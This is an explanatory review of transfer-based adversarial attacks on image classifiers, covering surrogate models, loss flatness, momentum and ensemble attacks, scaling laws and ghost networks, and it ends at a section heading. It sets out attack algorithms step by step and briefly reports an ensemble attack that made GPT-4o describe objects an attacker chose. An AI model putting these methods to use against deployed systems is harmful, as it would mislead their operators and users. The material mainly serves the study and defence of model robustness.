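# Flat surrogate models for transferable adversarial attacks

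## What a surrogate attack is and what flatness means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph, and the attacker adds noise that a person barely notices, if at all, but that makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. Most attackers compute this noise from the model's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. An attacker who doesn't have the model they want to fool, called the target model, can compute the noise on a different one, called the surrogate model. The adversarial example transfers if it also fools the target.

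Surrogates differ widely in how often their examples transfer. Since 2022, researchers have linked good transfer to flatness. A surrogate is flat if its loss (the measure of error that training minimises) changes little under small perturbations. It is less clear whether flatness causes the transfer, and the answer depends on what exactly is flat.

### Attacking a model without access to it

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label, and found one for every sample they tried. The changes also carried over between networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on a network with two layers of 100, while random noise of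 a larger average size caused no errors. In the opposite direction the error rate was 6.6%, about a third as high, so the choice of surrogate affected how well the attack transferred.

The size of the change needs a limit, or the attacker could paste in another picture. This limit is the perturbation budget, epsilon, and it usually applies to each pixel value separately. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why a tiny budget per pixel can be enough to fool a model. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by epsilon × m × n. The output change therefore grows with n, even though epsilon stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so tiny changes to each value can add up to a large change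 in the output.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows four steps up or down. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments at 16/255 or below, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Some experiments instead limit the straight-line (L2) distance between the two images, which lets a few pixels change a lot if the others change little.

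In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, while black-box attackers have less. Some black-box attackers send the target many inputs and work from the scores or labels it returns, and some use those answers to train a surrogate that imitates the target. In the transfer setting, the attacker has no access to the target's weights or gradients and sends it no queries. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) favored this setting, arguing that the query-based approach needs far too many queries on a large dataset. They attributed transfer to different models learning similar decision boundaries around a given image.

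The attacker does need a surrogate model for the same task. In most of the experiments, the surrogate and target were both trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, which makes the attack easier than it would be in many real situations. The usual measure is the transfer rate, the percentage of examples crafted on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. Careful experimenters start from images that every model in the test classifies correctly, since otherwise the target's ordinary mistakes would count as successes. Most of the work concerns untargeted attacks, which succeed if the target gives any wrong answer.

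### The iterative attack and how it overfits

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value by epsilon in the direction of its sign, all in a single step. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with many smaller ones and called the result the basic iterative method (BIM). The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that BIM is also called I-FGSM.

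1. Start from the clean image, $x_0 = x$.
2. Feed the current image $x_t$ to the surrogate, compute the loss for the true label $y$, and backpropagate down to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget: a value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original returns to that limit, and a value outside 0 to 255 returns to the valid range.
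5. Repeat from step 2, for T steps in all.

In one line,

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\}.$$

With a budget of 16, a pixel that starts at 250 may end anywhere from 234 to 255. At this budget, Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps of 1, so a pixel that the gradient always pushes the same way reaches its limit after at most 16 steps and stays there. Many later experiments use ten steps of 1.6, which cannot exceed the budget, so clipping only keeps pixels within the valid range. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as essentially the same procedure started from random points inside the budget.

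Dong and colleagues added momentum. Their version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same total size, and takes the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

With μ = 0 this is plain I-FGSM. With μ = 1, the value that worked best in their tests, all earlier gradients count equally.

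The three attacks give very different results on models other than the surrogate. The table shows the original results of Dong and colleagues alongside a replication on other networks from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred transfer attacks. All figures are percentages of misclassified images at a budget of 16/255. Inception, ResNet and VGG are families of image classifiers.

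| Attack | Dong and colleagues: Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 (target) | Wang and colleagues: ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 36.5 |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 57.9 |

A ten-step attack fools the surrogate almost every time but fools the target less often than a single-step attack does. Dong and colleagues described this as overfitting. A single large step is computed as if the loss were linear out to the edge of the budget, so it doesn't fully exploit the surrogate. Many small steps follow every bend in the surrogate's loss, including bends that no other model shares, and end at a local maximum specific to that network. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, the success rate of I-FGSM on the targets gradually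 fell, while that of the momentum version stayed high.

They argued that momentum steadies the direction of travel and so carries the image past these private maxima, and they did measure steadier directions. They also mentioned another possible explanation, that steady movement makes the total perturbation larger. A pixel that alternates between moving up and down ends near where it began, whereas one that keeps moving the same way uses its whole budget. Two attacks with the same budget per pixel can therefore add quite different amounts of noise.

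The word "overfitting" comes from an analogy that Dong and colleagues spelled out. Crafting an adversarial example is like training a model, with the pixels as the weights and the surrogate as the training data. Transfer corresponds to generalisation, a trained model's ability to handle new data. Flatness entered the discussion through the same analogy, because of an old argument in machine learning that flat minima generalise better.

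### Residual networks and skip connections

ResNet-50 is a very common surrogate in these experiments, and some of the methods for improving surrogates depend on how it works. It is a residual network, which is to say a stack of blocks that each add a correction to their input. In the simplified form that Wang and colleagues give, a block computes

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + W_{i+1}^{\top}\,\sigma(W_i^{\top} z_i),$$

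where $z_i$ is the block's input, the $W$s are weight matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function, here the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The first term is the skip connection: the input passes through unchanged. The second is the residual module. During backpropagation the gradient flows through both. If the modules of two successive blocks have slopes a and b, the slope of the pair is (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, where the 1 has travelled only along skip connections and the ab only through modules. An attacker can change the balance between these routes without retraining the network, and the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) does exactly that.

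### Loss over weights and loss over inputs

A network's loss depends on the image x, the label y and the network's weights w. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a fixed dataset, whereas an attack changes a single image to raise its loss. Because the weights stay fixed during an attack, Kurakin and colleagues left them out of their notation.

There are therefore two loss landscapes. In weight space, each point is a complete model (for ResNet-50, roughly 25 million numbers), and the points of interest are minima. In input space, each point is an image, and the attacker looks for maxima. A surrogate is flat in weight space if small changes to its weights barely alter its loss on ordinary images. An adversarial example is flat in input space if small further changes to the image barely lower the loss the attack has reached.

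Researchers often don't specify which kind of flatness they mean. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022), which builds surrogates from weights collected during extra training, distinguishes the two but calls input space "feature space", a term that elsewhere refers to a network's internal activations. Wang and colleagues recommend placing adversarial examples in "flat local minima", although the attacks increase the loss.

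There is some reason to expect flatness in weight space and flatness in input space to go together. Suppose the first layer multiplies the image x by a matrix W. For any small change δx to the image, some change δW to the matrix has the same effect on that image, so that (W + δW)x = W(x + δx). If small changes to W barely affect the network's output, then the matching changes to the image barely affect it either. But the match is only approximate for convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights all over the image. More importantly, measurements in weight space normally use clean images, and an adversarial example is some distance from any clean image. One kind of flatness therefore does not guarantee the other, and experimenters have to measure both.

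### Three measures of sharpness

Sharpness is the opposite of flatness, and the most direct measure of it is the worst increase in loss within a given radius ρ:

$$\max_{\lVert e \rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w + e) - L(w).$$

*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023), which studies how a surrogate's training affects transfer, gives this definition for weight space. Its value depends on ρ, and finding the exact maximum over millions of dimensions is hard.

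The other two measures come from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so a small step e raises the loss by about ½ eᵀHe. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and a step of length ρ in that direction raises the loss by about ½ρ² times that eigenvalue. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the average curvature, which determines how much a step in a random direction raises the loss on average.

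Average and worst-case measures of flatness can disagree. For example, suppose one minimum in two dimensions has curvatures 20 and 2, and another has 11 and 11. Both have a trace of 22, and a random step of length 0.5 raises the loss by 1.375 on average at either. The worst step of that length raises it by 2.5 at the first minimum and 1.375 at the second. A method can therefore lower the trace without reducing the curvature in the sharpest direction.

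The same quantities can be defined in input space by replacing the weights w with the image x and measuring how much the loss falls instead of how much it rises. Model smoothness means low curvature in input space, so the gradient with respect to the image changes little as the image changes.

### Why a wide peak might survive a mismatch

The attacker increases the surrogate's loss, but the attack's success depends on the target's loss. In the LGV paper, Gubri and colleagues proposed that the two models' loss surfaces have similar shapes but are slightly shifted relative to each other. They called this the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis and based it on an argument about generalisation in which the loss on test data is a shifted copy of the loss on training data.

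One dimension is enough to see the idea. Near its peak let the surrogate's loss be

$$L(x) = 3 - \tfrac{k}{2}\,d^2,$$

where d is the distance from the peak and k is the curvature. Let the target's loss have the same height and the same curvature, with its peak 0.5 away. The attack finds the surrogate's peak exactly, so at that point d = 0.5 for the target. With k = 2 the target's loss there is 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. With k = 20 it is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.

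That difference can decide whether the attack succeeds. The standard classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%, so the target model still classifies the input correctly. A loss of 2.75 corresponds to about 6%, and with ten classes, some wrong class must then have a higher probability.

This intuition needs to be tested. The example's largest assumption is that the surrogate and target share the same k. An attacker can choose a flatter surrogate but can't change the target's curvature. If the target stays at k = 20 and its peak stays 0.5 away, switching to a surrogate with k = 2 doesn't help, because the target's loss at the chosen point is still 0.5. A flat surrogate helps only if its wide peaks tend to lie where the target's loss is also high over a wide area, or if its peaks lie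 closer to the target's. Real adversarial examples also tend to lie at the edge of the budget, where the loss may still be rising, so they are often not at a peak.

Gubri and colleagues thought the shift most plausible between models of the same or related architecture. They did not expect every kind of flatness to help, because the flattest possible loss has no gradient anywhere, and a gradient-based attack needs one. Their plots of surrogate and target losses show such a shift, but they also found that flatness alone did not explain how well their surrogates transferred.

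### Changing the surrogate, the input or the optimiser

Attackers can reduce overfitting in several ways, only some of which change the surrogate. One way is to resize, shift or mix the image at random before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes these transformations as a response to overfitting by FGSM and PGD.

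Another option is to change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Some attacks do this by adding momentum, and others by looking for flat maxima in input space without changing the surrogate. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) first finds the nearby point where the loss is lowest, then raises the loss there. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) uses the difference between the current gradient and a reference gradient to steer the image towards flat regions. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports flatter peaks than earlier attacks reach on the same Inception-v3 surrogate. Its visual evidence is a set of loss plots for four randomly chosen images.

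Changing the surrogate alters the landscape itself. The attacker can train the network differently, use several networks or several weight settings of one network, or keep the weights and modify how signals and gradients pass through the network. Researchers classify these methods by different conventions. Wang and colleagues sort transfer attacks into six classes, placing LGV among the ensembles and SGM among "model-related" attacks. In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues count both as model augmentation and treat surrogate training separately.

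Surrogates and optimisers need to be distinguished because either can produce flatness and raise the transfer rate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF), an optimiser that seeks flat maxima, fooled VGG-16 with 95.3% of its examples, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM. Both used the same unmodified ResNet-50 as the surrogate. A high transfer rate is therefore weak evidence about a surrogate unless the comparison used the same attack. Combining the two approaches can also raise the transfer rate further. *Going Further* found that RAP, which works in input space, did best on a surrogate trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a radius in weight space. This suggests that the two methods have different effects, since otherwise adding one to the other would probably help little.

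## Attacking several separately trained models at once

An attacker with several surrogates can look for noise that fools all of them. If examples fail to transfer because they overfit to one network, noise that fools four should rely more on weaknesses the networks share. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs. They crafted each example on four of the models and tried it on the fifth.

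With one surrogate, between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples fooled another model, depending on the pair. With four surrogates, 94% to 100% fooled a fifth model, and the root-mean-square change fell from 23 pixel steps to about 17. That is still more noise than a budget of 16/255 allows, since it limits the root-mean-square change to 16.

Targeted attacks succeed only if the target model gives the label the attacker chose. At most 4% of those made on a single surrogate transferred. Using four surrogates raised the rate to 11% on GoogLeNet, 24% on VGG-16 and 38% to 46% on the ResNets. When the target was a ResNet, the ensemble always included two other ResNets, so the choice of members probably mattered as well as their number. The team also tried Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose model and training data they did not know. They judged subjectively that 18% of the targeted examples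 from an ensemble received a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those from VGG-16.

The gradients of the five models were almost perpendicular to each other on most images. If k gradients have equal length and are exactly perpendicular, their average has a cosine of 1/√k with each, which is 0.5 for four models and 0.125 for 64. A step along the average therefore raises each model's loss by only a fraction of what a step of the same size along that model's own gradient would. Liu and colleagues suggested that this is why single-step attacks on an ensemble may need large distortions. Yet when they plotted the area around one photograph, the boundaries of the regions where each model gave the correct label lined up well. VGG-16's region also contained a small hole that no other model shared, where it gave wrong labels. An attack on VGG-16 alone can end in such a hole, which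 is less likely when the attack targets four models.

### What averaging does to the gradient

An attacker can combine the models' outputs by averaging their logits, probabilities or losses. Logits are the raw scores a classifier computes for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, from which the loss is computed. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities, and Dong and colleagues compared all three methods.

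The difference is easiest to see with two classes. Let $p_k$ be the probability that model k gives the true class, $m_k$ the lead of the true class's logit over the other, and $w_k$ the model's weight in the ensemble. The gradient of one model's loss is $-(1-p_k)\nabla m_k$. For the ensemble, the three choices give

$$-\sum_k w_k(1-p_k)\nabla m_k, \qquad -\sum_k w_k\frac{p_k}{\bar p}(1-p_k)\nabla m_k, \qquad -(1-\hat p)\sum_k w_k\nabla m_k$$

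for losses, probabilities and logits respectively. Here $\bar p$ is the average probability, and $\hat p$ is the probability computed from the averaged logits.

Suppose two models have equal weights and equally steep logits, but one assigns the true class a probability of 99% and the other 50%. The table shows how strongly each model influences the change to the image, relative to the other, alongside the transfer rates that Dong and colleagues measured with their momentum attack at 16/255. They crafted the examples on three networks and tested them on a held-out fourth.

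| Averaged quantity | Pull of the confident model : the wavering one | Inception-v4 held out | ResNet-152 held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1 : 50 | 72.5% | 65.2% |
| Probabilities | 1 : 25 | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Logits | 1 : 1 | 81.2% | 69.6% |

Averaging logits worked best for every held-out model and every attack that Dong and colleagues tried. They attribute this to logits carrying finer detail about the models' outputs. A simpler explanation, suggested by the arithmetic, is that the other two averages give almost no weight to a model that is still confident in the correct label, even though that is the model the attack has yet to fool.

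Using several surrogates mattered more than the choice of averaging rule. Three surrogates with averaged logits beat the best single surrogate by 18 to 22 percentage points against each of the four held-out networks.

### The Common Weakness Attack

Averaging treats the surrogates as a sample of all possible targets, and with four or six of them the sample is small. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, asked what else an attacker could demand of an image besides a high average loss. They flip the sign of the loss, so their attacker minimises it, and the optimum $p_i$ of model i is the nearby image that fools that model best. Expanding each model's loss to second order around its own optimum gives

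$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i(p_i), y) + \tfrac12 (x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\right],$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian in input space.

They left the first term alone, citing results that local optima in neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. Without the factor ½, the expected second term is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H_i\rVert_F\right]\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2\right].$$

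The first factor measures sharpness because the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The second is the average squared distance from the image to each model's optimum. A "common weakness" is an image for which both factors are small.

This is the misalignment argument with a separate curvature and shift for each model. The bound assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated, which is doubtful. If a model's loss still has slope 1 at the image, the optimum is 0.05 away at a curvature of 20 and 0.5 away at a curvature of 2. At the same slope, the flatter model is therefore further from its optimum, and its second-order term is ten times larger. Flatness helps at a given distance, so the attack also needs the closeness condition.

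Measuring the distances directly is impractical, so Chen and colleagues bounded them using the dot products between the surrogates' gradients. At the optimum of the ensemble, the gradients add up to zero. With two surrogates, this makes them equal and opposite, so their dot product is negative unless both gradients are zero, in which case the image is at both optima. In practice, the algorithm divides each gradient by its length and increases the cosine between them, which is related to the dot product in the bound but not the same quantity.

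One round of the attack goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole ensemble and take a small step the wrong way, to a nearby point where the attack does worse.
2. From there, go through the surrogates one at a time. For each, compute its gradient at the current point, normalise it, and take a small step that improves the attack on that surrogate.
3. Add the total displacement since the start of the round to a running momentum term.
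4. Return to the starting image, move every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of that term, and clip to the budget.

Step 1 applies sharpness-aware minimisation to the pixels instead of the weights. It improves the attack from a neighbouring point chosen because the attack does badly there, which favours regions where the attack also works at neighbouring points. Step 2 addresses closeness. Each gradient after the first is taken at a point that earlier surrogates have already shifted, and an expansion in the step size shows that this adds, on average, a push towards images where the gradients agree. Step 2 does not require second derivatives.

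Chen and colleagues used 1,000 images, ten rounds and six surrogates. Four of the surrogates were ordinary ResNets, and the other two were adversarially trained, meaning they had learned from adversarial examples to resist them. One of these two was an XCiT, a relative of the vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. Of the 31 targets, 16 had ordinary training, eight had adversarial training and seven used other defences.

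With perturbations of up to 16/255, the attack beat the momentum attack with averaged logits by about 30 percentage points on state-of-the-art defended models. Combined with an input transformation, it fooled most of the ordinary targets more than 99% of the time. The results were much weaker at 4/255. The attack fooled VGG-16 with 76.5% of the examples, against 67.0% for the momentum attack, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with 24.6%, against 20.5%. Each round takes twice as much computation as a round of the momentum attack, but the method still led on average across all 31 targets when it was cut to five rounds.

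The plain iterative attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 38.6% of its examples at a budget of 4/255 and 41.0% at 16/255. Quadrupling the budget made little difference, so the network probably mislabels many of these photographs without any attack. Success rates on adversarially trained targets may therefore overstate the attack's effect.

### Strong members and disagreeing members

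Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, took a more general approach. They imagine a distribution over all the models a target might come from. For an adversarial example z, let $L_P(z)$ be the expected loss over that distribution, and let $z^*$ be the example within the budget for which it is highest. The transferability error is the shortfall,

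$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z).$$

The attacker cannot compute $L_P$, so they maximise the average loss over $N$ surrogates instead. The resulting error is at most twice the largest gap between this average and $L_P$.

For squared-error loss, with model output f(x) and label y, the expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - \underbrace{(\bar f(x)-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\, f(x)}_{\text{diversity}},$$

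where $\bar f$ is the average output. This is the bias-variance decomposition from statistics, except that here the attacker wants both parts to be large. Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are strong and that disagree.

The two aims conflict because outputs are bounded, so the most damaging example makes every model give the same output. If the true label is 1 and outputs lie between −1 and 1, vulnerability is greatest when every model outputs −1, which gives a vulnerability of 4 and a diversity of 0. Diversity is greatest when half the models output 1 and half output −1, but then both terms equal 1 and their total is only 2.

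A higher expected loss also does not always mean a higher transfer rate. In the split case, half of the models still classify the image correctly. If every model outputs −0.4 instead, the expected loss is slightly lower, at 1.96, but all of them misclassify the image.

Their second result is an upper bound on the error for N surrogates. Part of it is proportional to a complexity term, which for a network with l layers is at most

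$$\frac{\left(\sqrt{(2\ln 2)\,l}+1\right)B\,P}{\sqrt N},$$

where B limits the size of the input and P is the product over the layers of the largest weight norms in the ensemble. The other part also contains 1/√N, along with a measure of how strongly the surrogates' weights depend on each other. The advice that follows is to use more surrogates, to make them less dependent, and to use simpler ones if the attack overfits. Quadrupling N halves the complexity term, but adding near-copies increases the dependence and may cancel the benefit in the other part. The bound gives directions and little sense of size: five layers with norms of 10 already make P equal to 100,000. Simpler models may also be more alike, so the last two pieces of advice can conflict, as the authors acknowledge.

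Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets of small images and attacked a ResNet-18. The success rate rose as they added surrogates, up to 18 in one attack. Over the steps of a single attack, the variance term was about ten times smaller than the loss. When they enlarged the ensemble on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it was about a hundred times smaller and sometimes fell. Disagreement, as measured by this term, therefore contributed very little. Varied surrogates could still help by increasing vulnerability, because an example that has to fool different kinds of network may do more damage to the average unseen one.

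### How transfer grows with the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (a different Liu), went up to 64 surrogates. They took public ImageNet models from some two dozen families, drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and attacked seven other models: Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8/255, 100 images and five chosen labels. The attack was the Common Weakness Attack combined with random changes to the image's frequency spectrum. For T surrogates, the success rate fitted

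$$\text{rate} = \alpha \log T + C.$$

Every doubling of the ensemble thus adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 adds as much as going from one to two, but requires 32 extra models instead of one. For a given label, the slope α depended on the target's architecture, while C varied with the settings of the attack.

The mean squared error of the fits was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical point was five or six percentage points off the line. Results varied most for small ensembles, because they depended heavily on which models were drawn. The line must also flatten eventually, since no rate can exceed 100%. Untargeted attacks came so close to 100% that the team had to lower the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see a trend.

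The theory of Liu and colleagues (2024) does not predict the logarithm. It assumes that the T surrogates are independent draws from one distribution, and it estimates the remaining gap in loss as about D/(2T) for an image with D values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 64 surrogates, that gap is 1,176, but the measured losses ranged from 0 to 10, so the ensembles were far too small for the formula to apply. The team treats the theorem only as a sign of convergence, because public models trained on the same dataset are not independent.

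The law's linear trend also appeared only with methods that reduce the conflict between gradients, such as the Common Weakness Attack. With the ordinary momentum attack, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew, as expected when gradients are nearly perpendicular. Success still rose, but more slowly and without following that trend.

The same approach worked on larger systems, including GPT-4o, then a current commercial model. The surrogates were 12 CLIP image encoders (networks trained to match pictures with captions). The attacker's chosen object appeared in 22% to 58% of GPT-4o's descriptions at 8/255 and in 52% to 99% at 16/255, depending on the label.

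In these experiments, a larger random ensemble is more likely to include a model similar to the target, and the pool contained ResNets when ResNeXts were among the targets. The slope therefore confounds the effect of ensemble size with the effect of including a similar model.

A later result suggests that an attack need not use all its surrogates at every step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tests an attack that selects a subset of its surrogates at each step. With two out of four per step, the average success rate over eight targets was 44.4%, against 45.2% for all four, while the time fell from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and the memory from 18.4 to 11.2 gigabytes. An ensemble of three surrogates reached 40.6%. Momentum may explain why the success rate fell so little, since its running sum already averages over the models.

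### Smoothing or diversity

An ensemble could help because averaging flattens the loss or because the members cover more kinds of target. These explanations overlap, since averaging flattens the loss only where the members differ. The Hessian of an average loss is the average of the Hessians, so if one surrogate has curvatures of 20 and 2 along two directions and another has 2 and 20, the average has 11 and 11. The sharpest curvature almost halves, although the trace stays the same. If both surrogates have curvatures of 20 and 2 along the same directions, so does the average.

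In some tests, Chen and colleagues ran the flatness step and the closeness step individually on two sets of surrogates, which helps to separate the effects. All the figures are transfer rates at 16/255. Only the runs with just ResNets include momentum, so comparisons within each set are safer than comparisons between the sets.

| Target | Four ResNets: neither step | Flatness step | Closeness step | Six mixed surrogates: neither step | Flatness step | Closeness step |
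|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 86.1 | 94.3 | 92.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.9 | 61.9 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 84.5 |
| Swin-S | 60.3 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 48.2 | 69.6 | 80.2 |
| MaxViT-T | 61.6 | 70.5 | 56.7 | 49.7 | 71.1 | 78.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 34.1 | 36.1 | 35.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 70.2 |

ViT, Swin and MaxViT are transformers or close to them, so they are quite unlike ResNets. When all four surrogates were ResNets, searching for flat regions added 9 to 11 points on these targets, while searching for agreement between the surrogates added nothing and sometimes did harm. Agreement may not have helped because the weaknesses the four surrogates share may be specific to ResNets.

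With the mixed ensemble, the closeness step instead gains far more than the flatness step on all three targets, and it more than doubles the success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. One of the surrogates closely resembled that target, but including it did little by itself. Adding the two adversarially trained surrogates raised the ordinary momentum attack's success rate on this target only from 34.1% to 37.4%.

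Chen and colleagues explain that in simple averaging, the other surrogates outweigh the one that resembles the target. If so, part of the gain from the closeness step may come from its normalisation, which gives every surrogate equal weight, rather than from bringing the optima together. But they also found that a larger inner step, which puts more weight on agreement between the gradients, raised the success rate up to a point, so equal weighting is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

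The gains from the flattening and closeness steps also don't reliably add up. In the runs without momentum, using both steps did worse than the closeness step alone on all 16 ordinary targets, but better on all eight adversarially trained ones. Against a target unlike any of the surrogates, flattening is the more dependable step and adds about ten points. Including a surrogate related to the target can add 30 points or more, provided that the attack doesn't average away that surrogate's influence.

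## Making many models from one with dropout and altered skip connections

An ensemble normally needs several trained networks, and even competition teams generally used no more than ten because of the computation required. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018, published at AAAI in 2020), Li, Bai and colleagues instead make many slightly different networks from one trained network by randomly disturbing the signals inside it. They call these variants ghost networks because the attack creates each one when needed, without training it, and then discards it.

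### Dropout erosion and skip-connection erosion

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Li and colleagues use it during the attack and apply it to every block of the network. In their preliminary tests, switching only the network's existing dropout layers back on did not help transfer.

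Let $x_l$ be the signals entering layer l and $f_l$ the function that the layer computes. Dropout erosion replaces $f_l(x_l)$ with

$$f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l * x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right), \qquad r_l \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-\Lambda).$$

Each entry of $r_l$ is 0 with probability Λ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − Λ keeps the average input the same. With Λ = 0.2, for example, dropout keeps four in five units on average and increases their values by a quarter.

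Skip-connection erosion multiplies each skip connection by a random factor near 1 and leaves the residual module F alone:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda].$$

The slope of two successive blocks changes from 1 + a + b + ab in the earlier example to λ₁λ₂ + λ₁b + λ₂a + ab. Because the factors average 1, this kind of erosion doesn't, on average, give more weight to either the skip connections or the modules.

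For each network, Li and colleagues chose the Λ that reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by about 10%. For dropout erosion, Λ was 0.006 for Inception-v3 and 0.012 for Inception-v4. For skip-connection erosion, it was 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.16 for ResNet-101, 0.12 for ResNet-152 and 0.08 for Inception-ResNet-v2.

Deeper networks need a smaller Λ because the disturbances multiply. The three ResNets have 16, 33 and 50 residual blocks. If every block gets its own factor, the product of the factors has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.52 respectively. The three quite different ranges therefore produce nearly the same total disturbance.

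Li and colleagues used skip-connection erosion on the residual networks and dropout erosion on Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, which have no skip connections. Dropout doesn't require any particular architecture. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) applies it in the same way to face-recognition surrogates, using a new variant of the surrogate at each step.

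### A different variant at each step

Averaging the outputs of ten ghost networks would still cost ten times as much as attacking one network. Li and colleagues avoid this with what they call a longitudinal ensemble, which spreads the variants over the steps of the attack:

1. Draw new random masks or factors for the whole network.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image on this variant alone.
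3. Move the image by one step and clip it to the budget, as in an ordinary iterative attack.
4. Discard the variant and return to step 1.

A ten-step attack therefore uses ten variants but only ten forward and backward passes, the same number as an attack on the unmodified network. The only extra work is drawing random numbers and multiplying by them.

Li and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on six ordinary networks and tested them on those six plus three adversarially trained ones. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all nine models classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The table shows the momentum attack's transfer rate in percent, averaged over every model except the surrogate.

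| Network or networks attacked | Passes per step | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Inception-v3 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unmodified network | 1 | 29.4 | 13.7 |
| One ghost network for all steps | 1 | 17.4 | 5.6 |
| Ten ghost networks, one per step | 1 | 39.4 | 17.6 |
| The same ten ghost networks at every step | 10 | 44.5 | 17.9 |
| A hundred ghost networks, ten new ones per step | 10 | 50.6 | 28.3 |

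A single ghost network is a much worse surrogate than the original, so the benefit comes from switching between variants. On Inception-v3, averaging the same ten variants at every step takes ten times as much computation as using them one at a time and adds only 0.3 percentage points. Drawing ten new variants at each step adds another ten points with no further computation. For this model, using many different variants evidently matters more than averaging precisely over a few.

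### Ghost networks alongside real ensembles

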